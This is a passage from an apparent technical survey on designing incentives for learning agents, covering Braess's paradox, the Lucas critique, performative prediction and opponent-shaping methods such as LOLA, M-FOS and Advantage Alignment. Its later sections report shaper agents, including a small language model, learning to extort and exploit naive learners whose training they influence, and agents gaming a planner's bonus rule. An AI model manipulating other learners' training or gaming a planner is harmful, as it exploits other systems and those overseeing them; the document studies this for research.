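The values after relearning are the limits the agents approach. The frozen prediction is too optimistic for a bonus below 1 and far too pessimistic for a bonus above 1. The planner ranks the bonus of 1.1 below doing nothing, although that bonus is the best option in the table.

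It helps to split the effect of an intervention into two parts. If W(c, p) is welfare under bonus *c* when the agents cooperate with probabilities *p*, and p(c) is what they learn under that bonus, then

W(c, p(c)) − W(0, p) = [ W(c, p) − W(0, p) ] + [ W(c, p(c)) − W(c, p) ].

The first bracket is the direct effect, with behaviour unchanged, and the second is the effect of adaptation. Assuming frozen policies drops the second bracket. For a bonus of 1.1, the direct effect is 0 and adaptation adds 3, so the assumption discards the bonus's entire effect. In Cleanup, by contrast, moving the waste without changing its amount can have a direct effect, because its position can affect how much of it the agents clear with their existing policies, and so how many apples grow. OBOE can therefore work for changes to the state of the world, but the same approach is of little use to a planner that pays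 incentives.

### A road that looks harmless

Changes to a layout can go wrong too. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through A or through B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide, and each always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly between the two routes, so every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

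Now a planner considers adding a link from A to B, so short that crossing it takes no time. If all drivers keep to their old routes, nobody uses the link and every journey still takes 65 minutes. If just one driver tries the link, that driver's journey takes about 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes. On either calculation the link looks like a safe investment.

To see what happens as drivers adapt, let *x* of them use the link, coming equally from the two old routes. The journey times are

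- over the link: 40 + x/100 minutes,
- on either old route: 65 + x/200 minutes.

The link is quicker whatever the other drivers do, so they keep switching until all 4,000 use it, and every journey takes 80 minutes. A driver who returned alone to an old route would need 85 minutes, according to HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a Heidelberg University page that works through the same example. The direct effect of the link is zero, and adaptation adds 15 minutes to everybody's journey.

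The link shortens the average journey if few enough drivers use it. When x drivers use it, the average journey takes 65 − x/800 + x²/800,000 minutes. This is lowest, at about 64.7 minutes, when 500 drivers use the link, and the link makes the average journey longer only when more than 1,000 do. A planner that could direct the traffic would gain a little from building the link, but one that can only build roads should leave it out.

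Dietrich Braess described this paradox in 1968, in an article that Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. In his example, a new link raises the journey time from 83 to 92 when six units of traffic use the network. The effect depends on the volume of traffic. With two units, his formulas give a journey time of 61 without the link and 52 with it. With twenty units, the link makes no difference, because the narrow roads are so crowded that nobody takes the shortcut. On his web page, *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, Braess says that the result is counterintuitive but not a real paradox, and explains it by the difference between an equilibrium and an optimum.

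### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), raised the same problem about the large statistical models that economists were using to compare government policies. Such a model predicts the next state of the economy from the current one:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* contains the policy variables, such as tax rates, and ε is a random shock. Economists estimated the parameters θ from past data. To compare policies, they fed different future values of *x* into the model and kept θ the same. Lucas objected that θ summarises the decision rules of households and firms, who choose those rules in light of the policies they expect. If η describes the government's policy rule, the parameters should be θ(η), and a model that keeps the old θ is assuming frozen policies.

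He used the investment tax credit, which refunds firms part of the cost of new equipment, to show how large the error could be. Existing estimates treated any credit as permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to vanish next year has an additional reason to buy now. In Lucas's model, the effect of a credit that constantly comes and goes, relative to a permanent one, is

(2 + r − δ) / (r + δ),

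where *r* is the cost of capital and δ the rate at which equipment wears out. With his values of 0.14 and 0.15, the ratio is about 7. For a more realistic credit, which is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one, it is about 4.5. These figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic delay to reduce them somewhat. Still, the size of the credit is the same in every case. Only the rule behind it differs, and the standard method could be wrong by a factor of several.

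Lucas accepted that the models' short-term forecasts were good and improving. Forecasters kept them accurate by re-estimating the parameters often, and he suspected that the parameters drifted partly because people were adapting. He objected to economists taking this accuracy as evidence that the models could compare policies. Likewise, for OBOE, a low prediction error on recorded play would not be evidence of how agents behave after adapting, even if every edited state resembled the recordings.

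Lucas also rejected the argument that policymakers need only look a few months ahead, before behaviour has time to change. Some behaviour changes at once. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people know their income will recover, so they immediately spend a larger share of what they have left. Where behaviour changes slowly, policymakers should still consider the later consequences. His example was the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Models based on it roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation of his time, but not how the trade-off then worsened.

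The critique shows that holding parameters fixed can give misleading predictions, but the size of the error in a given economy has to be measured. Keynesian economists doubted that the critique explained the simultaneous rise of inflation and unemployment in the 1970s, and they tested for the shifts in behaviour that it predicts.

Lucas's remedy was to evaluate policy rules that people understand, because their responses are otherwise unpredictable. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* applied this to two existing models by recomputing people's expectations for each simulated policy. Agents that learn by trial and error can't learn a rule from an announcement, so the closest equivalent is a planner that follows one fixed rule long enough for them to learn what it does.

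### Stable and optimal choices

An obvious response is to keep updating the planner. It could choose an intervention under frozen policies, wait for the agents to adapt, record their policies again and choose again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this loop for predictive models that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces this problem to work on economic forecasting from 1928.

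Write D(w) for the data that people generate when a model with parameter *w* is in use, and Loss(w; D) for the model's average error on data D. Two kinds of model then deserve attention:

- a stable model *w*ₛ minimises Loss(w; D(wₛ)), so retraining on the data it produces returns the same model,
- an optimal model *w*ₒ minimises Loss(w; D(w)), so it has the lowest error after people have responded to it.

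A coin toss example from Perdomo and colleagues illustrates the difference. A coin carries a mark X, which is +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + *w*X, but the prediction affects the coin, so the true probability is, say, ½ + 0.2X + 0.2*w*X. Retraining replaces *w* with 0.2 + 0.2*w*. Starting from 0, this gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching the stable value 0.25, where the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The average squared error there is 0.1875. The optimal value of *w* is one third, with an error of about 0.1833. At that value the model is overconfident, but its more extreme predictions make the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Retraining doesn't settle on this value because it doesn't account for the model's influence on the coin.

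In the Prisoner's Dilemma the gap is much wider. Suppose the planner subtracts its payments from welfare and assumes frozen policies. It starts with no bonus, and the agents learn to defect. Since they never cooperate, every bonus has a predicted value of 2, and new recordings give the planner no reason to change it. If somebody sets the bonus to 1.1 by hand, both agents learn to cooperate, and the planner records them again. It now takes cooperation as given, so the predicted value of a bonus c is 6 − 2c, and withdrawing the bonus appears to save 2.2 without reducing cooperation. The planner withdraws it, and the agents go back to defecting. Every bonus below 1 is therefore stable, with a welfare of 2, while the best bonus, just above 1, is unstable. Collecting new data is not enough to fix this if the planner treats each recording as permanent.

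*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model, to which retraining converges, can have the highest error of all models once people have responded. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), however, stability is easier to certify than optimality, and the main algorithms for reaching it need only ordinary retraining. A planner can check stability with data from the policy it is already using, whereas optimality depends on how agents would respond to every policy it has not tried.

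### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues also prove when the loop converges. Let L measure how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, β how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data shift, and α how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ρ = Lβ/α < 1,

because each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most ρ. Roughly, people must respond to the model less strongly than the loss function resists being moved. Under a related condition, every stable model lies within a distance proportional to L/α of every optimal one, so the choice between them matters little when the model has little influence.

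If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever, and no stable model exists. Such sudden switches are common in practice. Farina and Perdomo note that doctors often treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold, so a tiny change in the prediction can abruptly change the outcome. They call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". The fully adapted agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma also switch suddenly, at a bonus of 1, so the guarantee does not cover them.

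*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that when this condition fails even slightly, with ρ just above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm.

One way around this barrier is to randomise. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no-regret learning leads to a more general kind of stability without any assumption about how people respond. The planner draws a model at random from a mixture for each deployment, and the mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the resulting data. Farina and Perdomo then reduced the number of deployments needed to find such a mixture. For a model with *d* parameters and a tolerance of ε, their method needs about d·log(1/ε) deployments, up to smaller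 factors, whereas the number for earlier methods grew as a power of 1/ε. This makes repeated adjustment far more practical when each deployment is expensive, but the method doesn't guarantee that the stable solution it finds is a good one.

### Performative reinforcement learning

A planner usually makes a series of decisions, and the earlier ones affect the situations it faces later. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to this case by letting the learner's policy change both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. It describes the environment's response with a mathematical function and doesn't assume that anyone behind that response is rational, which suits a planner that doesn't know how its agents learn.

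Their simplest example has one state and two actions. If the learner plays action *a* with probability *q*, then *a* gives a reward of ½ − εq and *b* gives ½ + εq, for some small positive ε. Always playing *b* is stable and earns ½ per step. Playing *a* a quarter of the time earns ½ + ε/8, because the occasional *a* raises the reward for *b*. But this policy is not stable, since a learner that took the current rewards as fixed would switch to always playing *b*.

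To make retraining converge, Mandal and colleagues add a penalty, with weight λ, that discourages the learner from concentrating on a few states and actions. They prove convergence to a stable policy when

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states, εᵣ and εₚ measure how strongly the rewards and transitions respond to the policy, and γ is the discount factor. This is a demanding condition. At γ = 0.9, the division by (1 − γ)⁴ alone multiplies the requirement by 10,000. A heavy penalty also pulls the learner away from the reward it is supposed to maximise.

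The method was tested in a grid world where a principal steers a shared vehicle towards a goal and a group of followers can overrule it, though doing so lowers their own reward. The followers respond to the principal's policy by a fixed formula with an adjustable sharpness. Retraining settled down when the followers responded smoothly and the penalty was large enough, but not when they responded very sharply. The followers don't learn from experience, so this tests the planner against a predictable response, which is easier than facing agents that are still learning.

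Later work relaxed some of these restrictions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) covers environments with very many states, and *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) covers several agents that learn separately. These methods aim for stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first method that provably reaches an approximately optimal policy in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of computation. The method tries slightly different policies, measures how well each does after the environment has responded, and uses the differences to estimate how to change the policy. The proof requires a smooth response and a strong enough penalty. The method also has to observe the response to every policy it tries, which brings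 back the burden that frozen policies were meant to avoid.

Most of this theory also assumes that the response depends only on the current policy. Perdomo and colleagues require a given model to produce the same data whenever someone deploys it. Learning agents can violate this. In the Stag Hunt, agents that have learned to cooperate keep cooperating after a bonus ends, while agents that never received one may keep defecting, so the same policy of paying nothing can lead to different outcomes. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment depend on its previous state as well as on the new policy. Retraining still converges under similar conditions, but they limit how strongly the past can matter.

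## Opponent shaping: how one learner influences another's learning

The performative methods measure the environment's response after it occurs. An agent that knows the others are learning can choose its behaviour to influence what they learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced this idea, now known as opponent shaping, to multi-agent reinforcement learning. Unlike a central planner, the shaper in this literature is a player with its own reward. The "opponent" is any other agent, even one that would gain from cooperating.

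### Why independent learners defect

Selfish agents can sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if they remember the last round. The best-known strategy for this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, and neither gains by deviating if future rounds matter enough. But always defecting is also an equilibrium, and independent learners usually reach that one.

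To see why, suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability q_C after agent 2 has cooperated and q_D after agent 2 has defected. The difference r = q_C − q_D measures how strongly agent 1 reciprocates. With the payoffs from the first section, cooperating costs agent 2 one point now. It also raises agent 1's chance of cooperating in the next round by r, and agent 1's cooperation is worth 3 points. If agent 2 cooperates with the same probability in every round, the slope of its average payoff in that probability is

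−1 + 3γr.

With a discount factor γ of 0.96, agent 2 learns to cooperate only if r is above about 0.35. Agents that start with random policies reciprocate only by accident, so r is usually too small and agent 2 learns to defect.

Agent 1 also has no reason to reciprocate more. It is a naive learner, meaning that it follows the gradient of its own return and treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. Against a partner that seems not to respond, it loses a point each time it cooperates, so learning lowers both q_C and q_D until r reaches zero.

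### The LOLA learning rule

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) changes what agent 1 maximises. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected returns, θ₁ and θ₂ their policy parameters, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ the slopes with respect to those parameters. If agent 2 is a naive learner with step size η, its next update is

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Agent 1 maximises the return it will get after that update, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small update, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

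V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

The update Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, because agent 1's policy affects which changes pay off for agent 2. Substituting the first equation into the second and differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the LOLA rule, with δ as agent 1's step size:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ [ ∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂ ].

A naive learner uses only ∇₁V₁. In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ is the benefit to agent 1 of a change in agent 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is agent 1's influence on the direction in which agent 2 learns. (The full derivative has one more term, because ∇₂V₁ also depends on θ₁. Foerster and colleagues leave it out to concentrate on the shaping.)

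In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the slope of V₂ in p₂ is −1 whatever agent 1 does. LOLA's extra term is therefore zero, and a LOLA agent defects like any other learner.

In the Stag Hunt, that slope is 2p₁ − 1, so agent 1 does have influence, and its own total slope becomes

(2p₂ − 1) + 2η(1 + 2p₁).

If both agents cooperate with probability 0.4 and η is 0.1, the naive slope is −0.2 and the extra term is 0.36. The total is 0.16, so a LOLA agent becomes more likely to cooperate, while a naive learner starting from the same point becomes less likely to.

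In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with memory can influence each other in a similar way. Agent 2's slope there is −1 + 3γr, so agent 1 can turn agent 2 towards cooperation by reciprocating more. The LOLA term rewards agent 1 for doing this, so tit-for-tat can emerge without anyone programming it.

### What LOLA achieved

Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for exploiting a cooperator and −3 for being exploited. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents earned an average of −1.06 per round and pairs of naive learners −1.98. When agents had to estimate the gradients from play, they earned −1.17 and −1.98 respectively. The paper reports a tit-for-tat probability of 81.0% for LOLA with exact gradients and 20.8% for naive learners. But the naive learners' returns are too low for a fifth of the pairs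 to have been cooperating steadily, so the returns are the safer measure of cooperation.

A LOLA agent paired with a naive learner earned −1.28, and the naive learner earned −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners, which earned −1.99 each in this comparison, but the LOLA agent gained more. Two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each. An agent therefore did better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever of the two rules its partner used.

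Foerster and colleagues also tested an agent that anticipated a LOLA update instead of a naive one. It earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than a second LOLA agent would have, so anticipating further levels of learning seemed to offer little gain. They cautioned that a search not limited to following gradients might still find a way to exploit LOLA.

### Arrogance and its repair

Two LOLA agents both make a false assumption, since each treats the other as naive. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, call the resulting behaviour "arrogant" and illustrate it with two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem. They pedal with forces *x* and *y*, and each wants to minimise a loss:

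L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

The squared term penalises forces that don't cancel, and the other term gives each rider a reason to pedal forwards. At any point where x + y = 1, neither rider gains by changing its force, and the losses add up to zero. Two LOLA riders overshoot these points. Each pushes harder because its learning rule predicts that the other will ease off, and they end up where

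x + y = (1 − 2α) / (1 − 4α),

with α as the learning rate. At α = 0.1 the sum is 4/3 and the average loss is 4/9, so both riders pay for the mistake.

The losses can be far larger. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of Chicken in which two drivers who both go straight lose 100 each, while two who both swerve lose nothing. LOLA agents learned to go straight to make the other driver swerve. This worked against naive learners, but when two LOLA agents played each other, they averaged −85.96.

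Letcher and colleagues compared LOLA with an older method, LookAhead, which predicts the other agent's next step but treats that step as fixed. LookAhead settles reliably near stable points, but it has no shaping term. In the Stag Hunt example its slope is −0.24, so it moves towards defection, and it also mostly defects in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) starts with LookAhead's update and adds a fraction *p* of LOLA's shaping term. It reduces *p* whenever the full term would push the update against LookAhead's direction, and reduces it further as the agents approach a stable point.

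With small enough steps, SOS provably converges when it starts near a stable point. In 300 runs of the tandem game, its average loss fell to zero, and in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma it learned tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA. But in the Stag Hunt example, the safeguard forces SOS to follow LookAhead towards defection, while LOLA escapes it.

*COLA* (2022) addresses the false assumption directly by looking for update rules that correctly predict each other. But SOS and COLA, like LOLA, look only a step ahead and need second derivatives, which are noisy when agents estimate them from play.

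They also need the other agent's parameters, reward and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating the parameters from observed behaviour in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin is its colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% of the time when they had to estimate them.

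### Shaping a whole learning run

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), the method of Lu and colleagues, dispenses with derivatives of the other agent's learning. It treats the opponent's whole learning run as one long game, the meta-game:

- the state consists of both agents' current policies,
- the shaper's action is to choose the policy it will use in the next episode of the ordinary game,
- the reward is the shaper's return in that episode, after which the opponent updates its policy by its own learning rule.

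In the matrix games, a run lasts for 100 updates. Ordinary reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm improves the shaper's strategy over many runs, each against a fresh opponent. The shaper can accept a poor return in early episodes if this influences the opponent in a way that raises the shaper's return later. It still observes the opponent's policy in the matrix games, but in the Coin Game it sees only past play.

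The table gives average rewards per round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the LOLA experiments.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS, reinforcement learning | LOLA | −1.03 | −1.02 |
| M-FOS, genetic algorithm | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
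| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS scored higher than it would have under mutual cooperation, and the learner scored lower than it would have under mutual defection. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative. It then alternated between milder exploitation and outright defection, and the learner adapted too slowly to protect itself. The genetic algorithm found a way to exploit LOLA but reinforcement learning did not, which supports the warning about broader search.

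### Extortion

The milder exploitation resembles a strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. An extortioner reciprocates just enough to make cooperation the opponent's best response, while keeping a larger share of the gains. Take the payoffs from the first section, where mutual defection pays 1, and suppose the extortioner's gain over that level is always three times the opponent's. The opponent can then raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. If it gives in and always cooperates, the extortioner defects in 40% of rounds, which gives

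extortioner: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4,

opponent: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8.

The opponent does better than under mutual defection, so a learner that follows its own reward accepts the arrangement. Lu and colleagues saw this pattern most clearly when they gave the opponent the best response to M-FOS's next policy in each episode. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, and the payoffs were close to the linear relationship that defines this kind of extortion.

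M-FOS also cooperated with a copy of itself, but this required a training schedule in which each shaper began against naive learners and Lu and colleagues gradually replaced these with other shapers. Training two shapers against each other from the start would have been ordinary independent learning in the meta-game, with the same sensitivity to starting points. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) states that training against naive learners commonly produces exploitation, while training shapers against each other produces reciprocity.

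### The same shaper in a larger game

M-FOS uses one network to play and another to choose how to play. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, combined the two into a single recurrent network called Shaper. It remembers what happened within an episode, which it needs to reciprocate. It also keeps its memory between episodes, so it can track changes in the opponent's behaviour. In one test, the opponent stopped learning after two episodes. Shaper switched to exploiting the fixed policy and earned −0.8 per round, compared with −1.25 for a version without memory across episodes.

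In the plain repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Shaper exploited a naive learner even more than M-FOS did, earning −0.1 per round while the learner earned −2.8. But both agents gained in a grid-world version of the game, where agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When two agents meet, the mix of coins each holds sets its probability of cooperating. Shaper earned 22.44 per episode and its naive partner 21.49, while two naive learners trained together earned only 5.56 each.

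The shaper achieved this by picking up almost all the coins in the early episodes, especially the defect coins. Its partner found mostly cooperate coins, earned rewards while holding them, and learned to collect more of them. A planner that edits the state of the world does something similar, but the shaper could change the state only through its own moves.

A shaper that controls its opponent's surroundings can also prevent the opponent from learning anything. In the Coin Game, Khan and colleagues found that a trained shaper could take every coin before a beginner reached one. They therefore recommend checking that new agents can still learn against a skilled partner that isn't a shaper. Without that check, a high score for the shaper may show only that its opponent never learned to play.

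### Shaping between language models

Language models can also shape one another. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the meta-game to them with a method called ShapeLLM. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters, and each chose its move by producing a single token. The naive agent updated its parameters after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after a trial of five episodes. The shaper's prompt also contained running totals of how often each outcome had occurred.

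The experiments use the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as the first section. Two naive models learned to defect and earned 1.00 each. When one of the two was a shaper, it earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, averaged over five training runs. The shaper earned more than it could have through the kind of extortion Press and Dyson described, which can't push an opponent below 1 and so limits the extortioner to about 3.67. During training, the shaper cut its own cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it almost to zero.

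The shaper did about as well against opponents that began by cooperating 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. To check whether the extra information in the prompt explained the result, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a naive model the running totals for the current episode. Play still ended in mutual defection.

When the agents' interests were closer, the same method helped both. In a Stag Hunt where joint success pays 4, nine out of ten naive pairs settled on the worse equilibrium, for an average of 1.30 each. With a shaper, both agents earned 3.96. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, raising the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, while leaving the opponent's payoffs unchanged, led the shaper to cooperate instead of exploiting its opponent. The two cooperated almost fully, with the shaper earning 5.88 and the opponent 2.86.

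These are two-by-two games with one small model and no conversation between the agents, so they don't show how larger models that can negotiate would behave. However, the shaper can exploit the victim without access to it, as long as the victim keeps training on their interactions, which a deployed model could well do.

### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Shapers exploit naive learners, yet they often cooperate with each other. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested an explanation from earlier work by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, that being open to extortion makes cooperation possible. An agent that adapts to its partner can be extorted, but a partner can also draw it into cooperating by rewarding it. Neither works on an agent that always defects. When two adaptable agents try to extort each other, each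 one's rewards and punishments push the other towards cooperation.

Weis and colleagues trained sequence models, networks that take in the whole history of an episode and can adjust to a partner within it while their parameters stay fixed. They did not build a shaper or give any agent a model of the others' learning. Each agent played half of its training episodes against another learning agent and half against simple fixed policies, drawn at random, that react only to the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out during the 100 rounds of play.

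Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under both learning algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried. They returned to mutual defection when the researchers removed the fixed partners. The same happened when agents received information identifying their partner at the start, because they no longer needed to adapt during the episode.

A further series of experiments separated the steps:

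1. Agents trained only against the random fixed policies learned to recognise a partner's policy and respond to it within an episode.
2. The researchers froze one of these adaptable agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion and took the larger share of the reward.
3. When two of the extortioners trained against each other, both became more cooperative, first within episodes and then, as their parameters changed, across them.

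The third step alone might not last, because an agent could stop adapting to protect itself from extortion. In the full experiment the fixed partners prevent this, since an agent that stopped adapting would do badly against them. Each agent therefore has both roles: it learns quickly within an episode, where others can shape it, and slowly across episodes, where it learns to shape others. M-FOS assigns these roles to separate agents.

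The same agents defect in a population without the fixed partners, so the pool of partners matters as much as the learning algorithm, and somebody has to choose it. The evidence comes from a single two-player game with 10 training runs for each condition.

### Advantage Alignment

Other researchers have looked for a simpler form of LOLA that works in larger games. *LOQA* (2024) replaced the imagined learning step with an assumption about how the opponent chooses its actions. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced this approach to a short formula. It uses the advantage A, which measures how much better an outcome is for an agent than its average from the same state. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment replaces this with

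A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [ Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A₁(k) ] · A₂(t).

The sum in brackets records how well the interaction has been going for agent 1, with recent steps counting for more. A₂(t) is the benefit of the current step to agent 2, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The product's sign determines whether the extra term makes agent 1's current action more or less likely:

| | Action is good for agent 2 | Action is bad for agent 2 |
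|---|---|---|
| Past has been good for agent 1 | More likely | Less likely |
| Past has been bad for agent 1 | Less likely | More likely |

Suppose cooperating now lowers agent 1's payoff by one point and raises agent 2's by three, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and let βγ be 0.3. If the sum is +2, agent 1's adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.3 × 2 × 3 = 0.8, so it learns to cooperate. If the sum is −2, the adjusted advantage is −2.8, so it learns to defect. The formula makes agent 1 return favours and punish harm. This benefits agent 1 because agent 2 learns to repeat actions that lead agent 1 to treat it well later.

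The derivation assumes that agent 2 maximises its own return and that its probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's expected return. Agent 1 must also estimate agent 2's advantages, which requires information about agent 2's rewards, but the method needs no second derivatives. Duque and colleagues proved that, under a condition on how the policies depend on their parameters, LOLA's extra term is also built from products of the two agents' advantages.

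In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with the method learned something close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with copies of themselves and resisted exploitation by an agent that always defects. The extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, so the method doesn't push agents away from good equilibria as LOLA can. It also doesn't push them out of mutual defection, so cooperation has to take hold early in training. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models to train agents that cooperate but are hard to exploit.

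### A simulated market under climate risk

The method's largest economic test so far is InvestESG, a simulation of climate investment over 100 years. Five companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and three investors decide which companies to fund. Heatwaves, heavy rain and droughts destroy part of the companies' capital, and spending on reducing climate risk makes these events less likely for everyone.

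Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, found that the original simulation was hardly a social dilemma. Even investors that cared almost exclusively about companies' environmental record did not change the outcome. They proved that in a simplified version, a dilemma exists only when mitigation is moderately effective. If it is less effective, it isn't worth the money even for the group, and if it is more effective, a selfish company pays for it anyway. They made mitigation 70 times as effective as in the original calibration, so their results are for conditions very different from those the simulation was meant to describe.

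In that world, agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended with more total wealth than agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They reduced climate risk to its minimum of 0.48 while spending less on mitigation, because they spent mainly when risk was rising and shared the cost. They also spread investment more evenly across companies.

PPO agents trained to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards found the best outcome with two companies and two investors, but not in larger groups, probably because each agent's contribution was too hard to pick out from the total. Advantage Alignment still found the best outcome with up to ten agents.

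Shaping may not explain all of this success. Early in training, an agent's returns rise faster than its estimates of them, so its advantages are positive on average. The sum in the formula is then positive too, and the extra term rewards agent 1 for nearly anything that benefits the others, much like a shared reward. This bias fades as the estimates catch up, but the agents may already be cooperating by then. The companies also shared one set of parameters and the investors another, which makes it hard for one company to learn to exploit the rest. The PPO agents had separate parameters because sharing made them perform worse.

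### A planner as the shaper

The climate study has no central planner, and every shaper in these experiments influences others only through its own moves. A planner that sets payoffs has more direct control. Even in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where LOLA's extra term is zero, a bonus for cooperating changes the slope the agents follow. Baumann and colleagues built their planner on this version of the LOLA step.

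Control over payoffs also makes it easier to pursue a welfare goal. When Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding their shaper with the sum of both agents' payoffs, they found that the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects in equilibrium. This happens because each defection by the shaper lowers the sum by 2, whatever the opponent does, so the shaper reduces its own reward whenever it punishes the opponent. A planner, by contrast, can withhold a bonus from a defector without reducing welfare.

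A welfare goal removes the planner's motive to enrich itself, but it doesn't rule out exploitation. When M-FOS exploited a naive learner, the two agents' combined reward was −2.65 per round, compared with −3.96 for two naive learners. With the language models, the total rose from 2.00 to 4.06 while the opponent's own payoff fell from 1.00 to 0.10. Both cases are improvements by the sum of rewards. Full cooperation would score higher, but a planner that couldn't reach it might settle for an outcome in which one agent gains by making the other worse off. Including equality in the objective, as Zheng and colleagues do in Gather-Trade-Build, would penalise such outcomes.

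The agents may also learn to shape the planner. A planner that treats them as naive learners makes the same assumption as LOLA, and M-FOS showed that a more far-sighted agent can exploit that assumption. For example, if the planner raises a cooperation bonus whenever agents defect, agents that anticipate this have a reason to keep defecting until the bonus rises further.

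## Letting the agents relearn under each candidate design

Agents gain nothing by holding out for a larger bonus if the planner keeps the bonus fixed for a whole learning run. Fixing the design is also the most direct way to account for adaptation. The planner lets simulated agents learn under one design until their behaviour settles, scores the result, and then tries another design on fresh agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner finds that a large enough bonus leads to cooperation, which it would miss if it assumed that the agents' policies don't change.

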